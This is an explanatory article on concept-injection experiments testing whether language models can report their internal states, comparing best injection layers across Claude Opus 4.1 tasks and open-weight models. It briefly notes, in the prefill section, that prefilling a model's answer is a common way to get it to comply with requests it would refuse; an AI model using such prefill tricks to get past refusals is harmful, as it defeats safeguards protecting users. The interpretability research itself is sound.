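# Why the best layer for an activation intervention differs between tasks, and whether language models have one mechanism of self-report

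## Adding a vector to a model's activations, and what a layer sweep measures

Concept injection tests whether a large language model can report on its own internal state. An experimenter finds a pattern of numbers that represents a concept inside the model, such as bread, and adds it to the model's internal state while the model processes a prompt or generates an answer. The experimenter then asks the model whether it detects anything. Researchers have used the method since 2025 on Anthropic's Claude models and on models with public weights. They use "self-report" and "introspection" to mean an answer about an internal state that depends on that state, and they make no claim about consciousness.

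A language model has dozens of layers, and the result of an experiment can depend heavily on the layer at which the experimenter adds the pattern. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked a model which of nine sentences they had altered. It answered correctly on 89.6% of trials when they added the pattern at layer 0, and on 37.7% at layer 6 with the same relative strength. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment at many layers, which they call a layer sweep, and look for the layer with the highest score.

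The best layer for an intervention differs with the question asked. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found this in Claude Opus 4.1 and took it as evidence that self-report involves several mechanisms. How strongly a layer sweep supports that conclusion depends on what the sweep measures, which depends on how these models work.

### Layers, positions and the residual stream

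Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Google's Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers in each vector. The model's state on a given text is thus a grid of vectors, with one for each token position at each layer. Researchers call these vectors activations.

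Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network). Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights only to that position and earlier ones, multiplies the vectors there by a learned matrix, and takes a weighted sum of the results. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second learned matrix.

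Neither component replaces the vector it starts from. Each adds its output to it, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. For one token position:

h(L) = h(L−1) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(L) is the vector after layer L, a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts this total into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The program converts the logits into probabilities, uses them to pick the next token, appends that token to the text, and runs the computation again.

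A vector added at layer 20 cannot change anything in layers 0 to 19 during the same run, and it can affect other positions only through attention. Rubin and colleagues checked both points in OLMo 3 32B, a 64-layer model. Adding a vector after the layer they were recording did not change the recording. When they blocked all later text from attending to the altered sentence, the disturbance at later positions fell to exactly zero.

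### Computing a concept vector and injecting it

The usual recipe comes from Lindsey. The experimenter gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the residual stream at a chosen layer, at the last token before the model's answer. The experimenter then does the same for 100 baseline words (desks, jackets, gondolas and so on) and subtracts their average:

v = h(bread) − average of h(baseline words)

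The subtraction removes what all these prompts have in common, such as being short English requests for information. What remains is a direction that stands, more or less, for bread. Injection then changes the stream at layer L while the model works on some other text:

h(L) → h(L) + αv

The number α is the strength.

Suppose that activations have only four numbers, that the activation for "bread" is (5, 1, 3, 2), and that the baseline average is (4, 1, 1, 3). The concept vector v is the difference, (1, 0, 2, −1). If the model's stream at layer L holds (3, 2, 0, 1) while it reads an unrelated sentence, injecting v at strength 2 changes the stream to (5, 2, 4, −1). If the next layer added (0, 1, −1, 0) in both cases, the stream would hold (5, 3, 3, −1) with the injection and (3, 3, −1, 1) without it, and the difference would still be exactly 2v. In a real model, the next layer's output also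 changes because its input has changed. These further changes are the object of the experiment, since any report of the injection has to result from them.

The vectors are far longer in Gemma 3 27B. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that their concept vectors had a mean length of 4,664 before they multiplied them, usually by 4. Rubin and colleagues instead shrink each vector to length 1 and multiply it by the typical length of an activation at that layer, so a strength of 4 adds vectors of different lengths in the two papers.

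The experimenter also chooses at which token positions to intervene. In the main experiment, Lindsey injects the vector from just before the question until the end of the answer. Rubin and colleagues alter activations only on the words of one sentence in a list, and Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, alter them on only one of ten candidate tokens.

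### Why inject instead of simply asking

A language model asked about its thoughts will answer fluently whether or not the answer is related to its internal state, because it can imitate the many people who describe their own thoughts in its training text. Lindsey argues that conversation alone cannot show whether a model has real access to its internal state or is making up the answer.

An experimenter who injects a vector knows which vector was added and can check the model's report against it. They can also run the same prompt with no injection, or with a different vector, to see whether the report changes. If it does, the internal state is a cause of the report. Lindsey calls this grounding.

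A model may also report an injected thought because it has read its own output. In one of Lindsey's trials, with the vector for "amphitheaters" injected at a late layer, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, then wrote the word "amphitheaters" out of place, and only then reported an injected thought. Lindsey does not count such answers, because the model could have inferred the injection from its own text. Zou and colleagues rule this out by scoring only the first token of the answer, before the model has written anything it could read back.

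One remaining doubt is that an injection might simply make a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey tested for this with 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, and injection did not raise the rate of yes answers. But Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, did find this bias in their experiments, which is a good reason to ask the model which sentence received the injection instead of whether anything happened.

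It is also unclear how much the content of the vector matters. When Zou and colleagues replaced their concept vectors with random directions of the same length, the share of correctly located injections fell to between 0% and 6.7%. Rubin and colleagues found a much smaller gap when injecting at layer 6 of OLMo 3 32B, with 32.6% for random directions and 42.8% for concept vectors. Part of the disagreement is probably because Zou and colleagues had kept only the 300 concepts that their models located best. They also let their models answer "none", which Rubin and colleagues did not.

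The experimenter knows the exact numbers in the added vector, but as Lindsey concedes, the vector may have meanings for the model besides the intended one.

### How experimenters score the answers

The *detection rate* is the share of injected trials on which the model says that something was injected. It means little on its own, because a model that always says yes scores 100%.

The *false positive rate* is the share of trials without an injection in which the model reports one. Lindsey's production Claude models gave no false positives in 100 such trials. Macar and colleagues measured a rate of 42.3% in the base version of Gemma 3 27B (the model before any training as an assistant), so its detection rate of about 40% is no evidence that the model can detect injections.

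The *identification rate* is the share of injected trials on which the model names the right concept. Macar and colleagues measure it in two ways. In one, they count trials on which the model both detects the injection and names the concept correctly. In the other, which uses separate trials, they begin the model's answer with a sentence claiming detection (a prefill), and the model then names the concept. The prefilled test is easier because a bread vector added late in the model can directly raise the score of the word "bread" without the model detecting anything unusual.

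*Localisation accuracy* is the share of injected trials on which the model picks the altered sentence or token from a list. Hahami and colleagues measured accuracies of up to 88% on lists of ten sentences, where guessing gives 10%.

A localisation test also needs trials without an injection if "none" is a possible answer. In one setting of the test by Zou and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B located 35.7% of injections but answered "none" on only four of 30 prompts without one. Its answers carried some information about where an injection was, but almost none about whether there had been one.

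### Four things called "the layer"

A paper that reports results "at layer 20" may mean any of four things.

The *extraction layer* is where the experimenter records the activations used to compute the concept vector. The *injection layer* is where the experimenter adds the vector. Most self-report studies use the same layer for both, but the two can differ. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) studied a different task, replacing a long prompt with activations. It varied the two layers separately in Llama 3.1 8B and got its best results by extracting at layer 12 and injecting at layer 2.

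The *reacting layers* contain the components whose output changes in response to the injection and so affects the answer. These layers can come many layers after the injection. For each of three models, Zou and colleagues injected at the layer that gave the best localisation accuracy, then searched for the attention heads that influence the answers. One set of heads affects whether the model reports any position, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position. Layer numbers start at 0.

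| Model | Number of layers | Extraction and injection layer | Layers searched for heads that affect whether a position is reported | Layer of the heads that select the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 3 | 17–23 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0 | 13–16 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 0 | 21–28 | 29 |

The fourth column lists the layer ranges that Zou and colleagues searched, so these ranges partly reflect a prior choice. In Gemma, they also searched a wider range, layers 12 to 27, and at least 27 of the 32 selected heads were still in layers 21 to 27.

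The *readout layer* is the layer where an experimenter measures the effect directly from the activations. Rubin and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts which sentence was altered from the activation at the prompt's last token. They injected at layer 0 and read at layer 24. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). A probe's success shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it.

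What can be read from a finished model's activations can also differ from what the model reports. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to an intermediate layer as if it were the last. It found clear signs of detection inside the model, but these faded in the final layers, and the written answers by default denied any injection.

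### What a sweep varies

A layer sweep varies the injection layer, but the experimenter usually also recomputes the concept vector at each layer, so the extraction layer changes too. Lindsey acknowledges that a peak in the curve reflects both how well that layer represents the concept and how the rest of the model processes it. Vectors labeled "bread" from layers 3 and 40 may be quite different stimuli.

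Scores can also drop for different reasons at different settings. Claude Opus 4.1 typically reports nothing when the injection is too weak, and when it is too strong, the answer fills up with the concept or becomes garbled. At late layers, the model sometimes mentions the concept without reporting an injection. All of these count as failures, so a single curve of success rates does not distinguish them.

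A layer sweep gives only indirect information about which components respond to the injected vector. If an injection at layer 37 changes the answer, some component after layer 37 must have responded to it. That component could be in layer 38 or layer 60, and it could respond just as well to an injection at layer 10. The score might fall at later injection layers because the vector enters too late for some necessary component, or equally because the vector or its strength suits those layers less well.

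Finding the components requires experiments that act on them directly. *Activation patching* overwrites some activations in one run with those saved from another and measures how the output changes. Copying activations from a run with the injected vector into a run without it tests whether they are sufficient to produce a report. Copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) draws this distinction.

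*Ablation* replaces a component's output with zeros or with its average output over many inputs. If the behaviour breaks, the component was necessary for it under those conditions, but if the behaviour survives, a backup component may have taken over.

Macar and colleagues ablated the MLPs of Gemma 3 27B one layer at a time, with the injection at either layer 29 or layer 37. The MLP in layer 45 mattered most for detection in both cases. With the injection at layer 37, ablating this MLP cut the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%.

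## Claude Opus 4.1: three self-report tasks and two best layers

Lindsey argues for several mechanisms using layer sweeps, without any ablation or activation patching. Anthropic published the study in 2025, and a version with the same experiments followed in January 2026. In two of the study's three self-report tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 did best when the injection came about two thirds of the way through its layers. In the third, which concerns words that someone else put into the model's answer, the best layer was slightly past the middle, and injection at the two-thirds layer was not effective.

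The tasks share 50 concept vectors, made from words such as "dust", "trumpets", "secrecy" and "bread". Lindsey swept roughly evenly spaced layers across the whole model and ran 50 trials for each combination of layer and strength. The model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, so the same prompt could give different answers. A fourth experiment, on whether models can control their internal states, has no best injection layer to compare because Lindsey measured activations without injecting anything.

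### Reporting an injected thought

In the injected-thought task, a user introduces themselves as an interpretability researcher, explains that they can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind, and says that half the trials will contain a thought about a specific word. The user then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. Lindsey injected from just before this question onwards, at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and let the model write up to 100 tokens.

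Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. To succeed, an answer must be coherent, report an injected thought, and name the right concept or a closely related one. It must also report the thought before mentioning the concept, or at the same time. With the "ocean" vector, Claude Opus 4.1 once denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The injection clearly influenced this answer, but it counts as a failure.

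At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials (roughly 10 out of 50), with no false positives. Strengths 2 and 4 did about equally well, and at strength 2 the success rate peaked at one layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked better than concrete nouns, countries or famous people. A trial counted as a success only if the model both reported an injection and correctly named what was injected, so it may have detected injections more than 20% of the time.

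Lindsey checked whether injection biased the model towards yes by asking it 20 unrelated questions, half factual ("Do snakes have eyelids?") and half about the model ("Are you a human?"). Injection did not raise the share of yes answers, so a large general bias is unlikely. A small bias is still possible, because it could change an uncertain answer without changing an obvious one.

Lindsey also asked a vaguer question, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the set-up, while injecting concept vectors at the best layer with strength 2. Yes answers rose from 20% to 42% of 50 trials, but only two answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. In one, with the "amphitheaters" vector, it described concert halls within its processing. In the other additional yes answers, the model could have detected the injection without identifying the concept, or the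 answers could reflect the kind of bias that the unrelated questions were meant to rule out.

The vector might also make the model likely to talk about the vector's concept, and claiming to detect an injected thought might be the easiest way to bring it up. Lindsey therefore changed the question to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention bread with either answer. The detection rate was 18% over 50 trials, about the same as before, so this explanation probably does not account for much of the result.

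Random vectors worked less well than concept vectors. The model detected none of them until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it reported an injection on only 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors (the original multiplied by −1) did about as well at strength 4 as ordinary ones, although the opposite of "bread minus the average word" has no obvious meaning. With both random and reversed vectors, the model reported noticing words such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", with no visible pattern. Lindsey suspects the model made these words up, but notes that it may still have really detected the injections.

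### Naming an injected concept while copying a sentence

Concept vectors come from activations on text, so injecting a bread vector might have the same effect as putting the word "bread" in the prompt. The model would then be reporting something it seemed to have read. Lindsey tests this by giving the model an ordinary sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and injecting a vector for an unrelated concept only on the sentence's tokens.

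He runs two separate prompts. One asks the model what word it thinks about when it reads the line, and the other asks it to repeat the line. Both include "Answer immediately". He uses strengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Answers can have at most 5 tokens for naming the word and 15 for copying the line.

Claude Sonnet 4 scores the naming task. It receives the answer and a list of ten words, including the injected concept, and picks the word most related to the answer. Random guessing would score 10%. The test is lenient because if a bread vector were injected, the answer "flour" would pass as long as no other word on the list was closer to it. A program scores the copying task by checking whether the answer contains the whole sentence, ignoring capitalization.

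At intermediate strengths and within a certain range of layers, Claude Opus 4.1 could both name the injected concept and copy the sentence. The best layer was the same as in the injected-thought task. All the models Lindsey tested did well above chance when he counted a sentence and concept pair as correct only if both answers were correct.

The copying results show that the injection did not overwrite the text. The naming results are weaker evidence of self-report than those of the injected-thought task, because the model doesn't have to detect anything unusual. It only has to produce a word, and an injected vector can make that word more likely. Lindsey does not find the result particularly surprising, since earlier research had found abstract representations in the middle and late layers. But he finds it interesting that the model names the injected concept when asked about its "thoughts"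 and copies the text when asked to repeat the line.

The path from the vector to the answer also differs between the two tasks. In the injected-thought task, the vector is present at the positions where the model writes its answer. In the naming task, it is present only on the sentence, so attention heads in later layers have to carry the concept to the answer.

### Disowning a prefilled word

People who use a language model through an API can often write the beginning of its answer. These prefills are a common way to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and developers train models to resist them. Lindsey wanted to know how a model can detect that someone else wrote a word in its answer.

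The prefill task begins with the same request as the naming task, but Lindsey writes the model's answer himself, using a random word such as "bread". The user then asks whether the model meant to say that or said it by accident. Normally the model correctly calls it an accident. When Lindsey repeats the conversation with the bread vector injected on the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled word, Claude Opus 4.1 more often claims that it meant to say "bread". It also makes up a reason why bread came to mind. In one example, it then recognised its explanation as bizarre and backed away from it.

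The model processes the whole conversation again when it produces a new answer, so the experimenter can alter its activations on the sentence even though the prefilled word is already in the text. Commenters gave this explanation in a LessWrong discussion of Lindsey's paper, after a reader found it odd that an experimenter could change what a model was "thinking" in an earlier turn.

Lindsey's measure is the apology rate, the share of trials on which the model disowns the word. Claude Sonnet 4 judges this from at most 20 tokens of the answer. The task uses the same injection strengths as the naming task, and again 50 pairs of sentences and words. A strong effect here means that the injection led the model to claim a word it had not chosen, whereas a good score on the other tasks means that the model answered correctly.

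Lindsey compares three conditions: no injection, the vector for the prefilled word, and the vector for a random other word. If any disturbance of the sentence made the model less apologetic, a "trumpets" vector would help it accept "bread", but only the matching vector reduced apologies. Injecting that vector after the prefill, on the tokens of the user's question, did not produce a similar drop, so the concept has to be present before the word appears. As in the naming task, he also checked that the model could still copy the sentence.

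Lindsey describes two ways a model could recognise that a word was not its own. It could infer from the text what it would have said, or it could retrieve an intention it had already computed. Intermediate cases are possible because attention can retrieve information from any stage of the earlier processing. The injection changes the activations but not the text, so a drop in apologies shows that the model's answer depends on more than the text.

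It is less clear that the model consults an intention. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Lindsey's paper suggests a more mundane explanation, that the injection makes the model less sure the sentence is unrelated to bread. "Bread" would then seem a sensible answer to that sentence, whoever wrote it. The copying check does not rule this out, because a model could repeat "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" word for word and still represent the sentence as related to bread.

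The drop in apologies was significant only within a certain range of layers and peaked slightly over halfway through the model. The injection was not effective at the layer that worked best in the other two tasks.

### What differs between the tasks

| | Injected-thought task | Naming task | Prefill task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question to the model | Do you detect an injected thought, and what is it about? | What word do you think about when you read this line? | Did you mean to say that word? |
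| Does the prompt mention injections? | Yes | No | No |
| Where the vector is added | From just before the question to the end of the answer | On the sentence | On the sentence |
| Strengths | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
| Maximum length of the answer | 100 tokens | 5 tokens (15 for copying) | 20 tokens |
| Score | Share of coherent answers that report a thought and name it correctly | Share of answers closest to the injected concept, with copying scored separately | Drop in the share of answers that disown the word |
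| Baseline | False positives without an injection (0 of 100) | 10% by guessing | Apology rate with no injection or another concept |
| Best layer in Claude Opus 4.1 | About two thirds through | About two thirds through | Slightly past halfway |

The injected-thought and prefill tasks differ in almost every row, so any of these differences might have moved the peak. The naming and prefill tasks are a much closer comparison. They use the same vectors, sentences and strengths, and add the vector at the same positions. Their conversations are also identical until the answer begins. Later text cannot affect earlier positions, so the same injection produces exactly the same activations in both tasks up to that point.

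Suppose Lindsey injects the bread vector on the sentence. If the model writes its own answer, it is most likely to say "bread" or something related when the injection is two-thirds of the way through the model. If Lindsey instead writes "bread" for the model and then asks about the word, an injection at that layer does not get the model to accept the word as its own, and the injection has to be nearer the middle.

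If the answer about the prefill depended only on the word the model had been about to say, the best layer for naming should have worked for the prefill as well. The evidence is not quite clean, because the naming score also accepts related words. The model may have been about to say "toast", which would give it some reason to disown "bread".

Even in this comparison, the two tasks use different questions and scores. Lindsey measures accuracy in one and a change in the apology rate in the other. In the prefill task, information about the concept also has to reach a later point in the conversation, after the prefilled word and the user's new question.

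Lindsey's extraction layer also changes with the injection layer, which complicates the comparison. At any one layer, the naming and prefill tasks use the same vector, so a poor bread vector at the two-thirds layer cannot by itself explain why naming works there and the prefill task does not. But the vectors from the two layers may contain different information. For instance, the middle-layer vector might contain more of the information the model uses to determine whether a word fits a sentence.

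### From two best layers to several mechanisms

Directly after the prefill results, Lindsey writes that the difference in layers indicates that no single mechanism supports introspection, but rather "a collection of different mechanisms invoked in different contexts". He is more cautious elsewhere. He writes in his overview that different forms of introspection "likely" involve different processes. In the discussion, he says only that reporting a thought and comparing an output with earlier thoughts "may" depend on entirely different mechanisms. He also says that each of his results is compatible with a wide variety of mechanisms.

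By similar reasoning, he suggests that the injected-thought and naming tasks share underlying mechanisms because they have the same best layer. Even if the peaks are real, that doesn't establish that either inference is sound.

Lindsey also speculates about the simplest circuits that could explain his results on each task, but he did not test any of them.

For the injected-thought task, he proposes an anomaly detector, which would respond when activations differ from their normal values in that context. A single MLP layer could implement a simple version, with one neuron for each direction it monitors. For example, one neuron might respond when activity along the bread direction is unusually high. The real mechanism would have to take the context into account, because strong bread activity is normal in a conversation about baking but unusual in one about interpretability research. It may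 also cover only some directions, which would explain why the model detects some concepts more easily than others.

It is not obvious why a model would have such a detector, since nobody injected concepts into it during training. Lindsey infers that the detector must have developed for some other purpose. It might also give the model little information about its ordinary states. Another commenter on Lindsey's paper makes this objection by comparing an injection to a tap on the shoulder, since noticing the tap does not show that a person can also feel their own heartbeat.

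For the naming task, Lindsey expects that different attention heads retrieve the text and the injected concept. The heads might be at different depths, with earlier ones copying text and later ones reporting "thoughts". This would explain why copying survives the injection, since heads before the injection layer could read the sentence before the vector is added. Or the text and the concept might lie along different directions in the same layers, and separate heads might read each one. In both cases, the instruction in the prompt determines which heads have an effect. Lindsey considers this fairly ordinary, because models must choose the right process for an instruction in many other tasks.

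For the prefill task, he suggests "concordance heads", a kind of attention head that Anthropic researchers described in 2025. To set the weight of an earlier position, an attention head computes a query q from the current position and a key k from the earlier one. The weight increases with their dot product:

score = q · k

In a concordance head for this task, the query would represent the word that appears in the answer, and the key would represent the word the model had intended. Normally "bread" would match nothing in the model's activations on a sentence about a clock, so the score would be low and the model would call the word an accident. Injecting the bread vector into the earlier activations would change the key and raise the score. Lindsey points out that tracking how likely each word was helps a model predict the text that follows, and could help a chat model notice prefills.

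These proposals do not fit easily with the inference that tasks with the same best layer share a mechanism. The injected-thought and naming tasks have the same best layer, but Lindsey proposes an anomaly detector for the injected-thought task and heads that retrieve a concept for the naming task. The two circuits could share some components, such as those that process the concept once it is in the residual stream. The shared best layer might then be evidence about those components, but very little evidence about how the model detects an injection.

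Lindsey also says the mechanism behind the prefill task appears to be in an earlier layer. But his sweep found only the best layer for injection, so the model could still use the same late components in both the naming and prefill tasks.

His general view depends only partly on the layers. He finds it more plausible that a model has several narrow circuits, some of which rely on processes unrelated to introspection, than that it has one sophisticated system that represents all its current "thoughts" and answers any question about them. He can imagine such a system, but his experiments provide no evidence for one.

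### Other Claude models

Lindsey tested nine production models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, but reports the difference in best layers only for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. These two models are closely related, so finding the difference in both is weaker evidence than finding it in two independently developed models.

A difference in best layer would probably be harder to see in the other models. In the injected-thought task, success usually peaks in the latter half of a model, but the peak is not always as sharp as in Claude Opus 4.1. In the prefill task, many of the other models show a drop in apologies, but a smaller one. With a broad peak, a weak effect and only 50 trials at each setting, chance could easily change which layer comes out best.

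Differences in training make comparisons between the models harder still. Lindsey also tested unreleased versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests, and some of these often reported injected thoughts when there were none. The base models he tested generally had high false positive rates too, and none reported injected thoughts more often with an injection than without one. He notes that the Claude models differ in too many ways for him to explain why their results differ.

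Lindsey used only one or a few prompts for each experiment and expects the results to depend on the wording, perhaps considerably. In the naming task, removing "Answer immediately" made the Opus models perform substantially worse. He did not report whether this change also affected which layer was best.

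## Layer sweeps of self-report in open-weight models

Lindsey ran his sweeps on Anthropic's models, with 50 trials at each setting. Other researchers have since repeated and varied the experiments on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and have often used far more concepts and trials. The best injection layers they report range from the first layer to about three quarters of the way through the model. Differences between the tasks explain some of this spread, but the researchers also used different models, altered different tokens and measured injection strength in different units.

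### Detection and identification in Gemma 3 27B

The closest counterpart to Lindsey's injected-thought task is a sweep of Gemma 3 27B by Macar and colleagues. They used nearly the same prompt, with Lindsey's 50 concepts and 450 more. Lindsey's score combined detection and identification, but they also plotted the two separately, using the prefilled version of the task for identification.

The detection rate is highest for injections in the middle layers, while the prefilled identification rate keeps rising towards the late layers. The two rates correlate positively only for injections in the middle-to-late layers. Macar and colleagues conclude that detection and identification involve mostly separate mechanisms, which may overlap in certain layers.

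This comparison is better controlled than the one between Lindsey's tasks, since the model, the concept vectors and the conversation are the same until the answer begins. But a vector added at a late layer directly raises the score of the concept's name, which could explain why identification improves there. The prefilled task would probably work best at late layers even in a model that couldn't examine its own state. The sweep does separate detection from identification, but identification in this form may have little to do with self-report.

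The averages also combine concepts that the model detects at very different rates. At layer 37 and strength 4, the mean detection rate was 38.2%, but the model detected 55 of the 500 concepts on at least 90% of trials and never detected 63. The rate was 100% for "garlic" and zero for "silk" and "mirrors". The layer with the highest average rate may therefore not be the best layer for a typical concept.

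Macar and colleagues kept the injection at layer 37 of 62, about 60% of the way through the model, for most of their other experiments. They chose this layer because it gave the highest share of trials in which the model both detected the injection and named it correctly, so it may not be the best layer for detection or naming alone.

They also injected at layer 75 of 94 (80%) in Qwen3 235B and at layer 25 of 64 (39%) in OLMo 3.1 32B. The main text does not explain these two choices. An appendix adds OLMo results for layers 19 and 22. In a separate experiment, Macar and colleagues removed the direction in the activations that underlies refusals, and OLMo's detection improved most with injection at layer 38. These results don't establish that 60%, 80% and 39% are the best depths for one task in the three models.

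### Detection without the right name

The effect of the choice of score is clearer in Qwen3 235B, because a second group swept the same model. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts at every fifth layer from 20 to 90. They did the same at every tenth layer in Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers. They reused Lindsey's prompt and injected from just before the question until the end of the answer.

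In Qwen, detection peaked at layer 30 (32% of the way through), where the model claimed to detect a thought in 53.9% of its coherent answers. Correct naming peaked at layer 70 (74% of the way through), at a rate of 13.9%. Both figures come from the same set of answers. An experimenter would choose layer 30 if they counted only detections, but layer 70 if they also required the right name. Layer 70 is close to the layer 75 that Macar and colleagues used.

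The second peak is less certain than the first because Lederman and Mahowald leave incoherent answers out of their percentages, and the share of coherent answers in Qwen dips sharply between layers 65 and 75. In Llama 3.1 405B, detection (31.7%) and correct naming (12.9%) both peaked at the same layer, layer 30, which is 24% of the way through the model.

When Qwen detected a thought but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" in 74.8% of cases. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Lederman and Mahowald infer that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects something unusual without identifying what it is. On this view, the model names the correct concept because the injected vector pushes it towards that concept as it writes.

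Part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They point out that the wrong names are unrelated to the injected concepts, but they had told the grading model to accept any related word as correct, so every wrong name had to be unrelated. The grading rule does not explain why so many of the wrong names were "apple".

Lederman and Mahowald ran a better test on Qwen by removing the vector at the end of the user's question, so that the model wrote its answer without it. Detection hardly changed. The model mentioned the injected concept about as often as before when the injection was between layers 20 and 40, but much less often when it was at layer 50 or later. The late peak in naming thus seems to depend on the vector still being there while the model writes. Changing which tokens carry the vector can change the shape of the layer curve, even with the same model and the same question.

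Lederman and Mahowald also gave the model a hint. They replaced its reply to the explanation of the experiment, which is "Ok." in Lindsey's prompt, with the name of the concept. With the hint, correct naming in Qwen rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4, and in both models naming gained more than detection at every layer. Without the hint, detection rates ranged from 19.0% to 36.6% between layers 20 and 80, whereas the first experiment gave 53.9% at layer 30 and 3.6% at layer 80. Given this mismatch, the gains are probably more reliable than the absolute rates.

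The early peak in detection also depends on the prompt. In one control, Qwen read a transcript of the experiment and judged whether the researcher had injected a thought into another model. With injection at early layers, it answered yes much less often than when the question was about itself. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence that the model has direct access to its own state. They then wrote a second transcript, in which the other model was Qwen itself, and the early-layer rates were low again. They now think the length of the prompt produced the gap. A sweep with the second transcript would not have found the same peak at layer 30, although the question would still have been about an injection into Qwen itself.

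At many other layers, Qwen said yes about the other model as often as about itself. It had no evidence about the other model, so at those layers its reports about itself may also reflect a tendency to say yes to such questions. Even at layer 30 and strength 6, where the control looks better, Qwen claimed on 29% of trials to feel that it had hands, and agreed on 16.3% of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its detection rate there, so this tendency does not account for all the detections.

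### A "yes" that depends on the layer

In Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model with 32 layers, the tendency to say yes explains all of the apparent detection of injected concepts. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept vector on the tokens of a single sentence and asked the model whether it had detected a thought there. They then compared the logits of "YES" and "NO" at the first token of the answer.

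Without an injection, "NO" led "YES" by 3.96. An injection at layer 0 with strength 5 moved the balance towards "YES" by 3.19. After Hahami and colleagues corrected for the model's initial preference for "NO", detection accuracy was 97.3%. But the same injection moved the balance by 3.22 on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. The model's answers about the injection contained no information beyond this general shift.

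A shift of 3.19 leaves "NO" ahead by 0.77, so on average the model would still have answered "NO". The corrected accuracy is a much more sensitive measure than the written answers scored by Lindsey and by Macar and colleagues.

The shift depends on the injection layer, which complicates a layer sweep. Averaged over strengths, it was 1.65 at layer 0 and 0.49 at layer 4, and it was slightly negative from layer 8 onwards. A sweep of the yes-or-no question in this model would therefore show layer 0 as clearly the best layer because of a bias.

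Larger models do not show such a general shift. Lederman and Mahowald put 20 unrelated questions to Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B under injection, and the models still answered "no" to nearly all the questions they normally answered that way. The exceptions were that Qwen said yes 22.7% of the time when asked whether it had a special interest in fruits, and Llama said yes 11.2% of the time when asked whether snakes have eyelids. But these are blunt factual questions. Qwen gave many more false yeses to the claims about hands and cows, which Lederman and Mahowald embedded in a prompt like the one about injections. A control with unrelated questions can therefore miss a bias that appears only with the experiment's own wording.

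### Finding the altered sentence

Hahami and colleagues avoided the bias by asking the model which of ten numbered sentences contained the injection. They wrote the start of its answer, which claimed a detection and stopped just before the sentence number, so the model only had to choose a number. A general push towards "yes" does not favour one number over another.

The best result, 88% correct, came at layer 2 with strength 5. Accuracy was 76% at layer 3 with the same strength and 65% at layer 4 with strength 8. From layer 11 onwards, accuracy was at or below chance.

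A second task, which asked a different question about the same kind of injection, had nearly the same best layer. Hahami and colleagues injected two sentences with different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. They ran each pair twice, swapping the strengths, so that any preference for one sentence would cancel out. With strengths of 3 and 7, the model was right 83% of the time at layer 3. Between layers 15 and 30 it averaged 47%, compared with 50% for guessing.

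To explain why only early injections work, Hahami and colleagues followed the effects of an injection at layer 2 through the model, using lists of five sentences:

- In layer 3, all 32 attention heads increased their attention from the last token most strongly to the altered sentence. In layers 20 to 31, only 37% of heads did so on average, where chance would be 20%.
- With the logit lens, they found the correct answer on 28% of trials at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20.
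- The disturbance in the residual stream shrank roughly exponentially, measured along the injected direction.

On their account, attention carries information about the altered sentence to the last token, and the model then needs another 10 to 15 layers to turn it into an answer. The disturbance fades in the meantime, and only an early injection leaves enough layers to produce the answer.

The results do not quite support this explanation. An injection at layer 11 still has 20 layers after it, more than the 10 to 15 it requires, yet localisation is already at chance. Fading does not support it much either, because a disturbance that begins at layer 20 has less time to fade by the end of the model than one that begins at layer 2. Hahami and colleagues also took all three measurements after an injection at layer 2, so they never observed how a late injection fails. The sweep would fit better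 if localisation needed particular heads in layers 3 to 8, where attention to the altered sentence was strongest, but they did not ablate any heads to test this.

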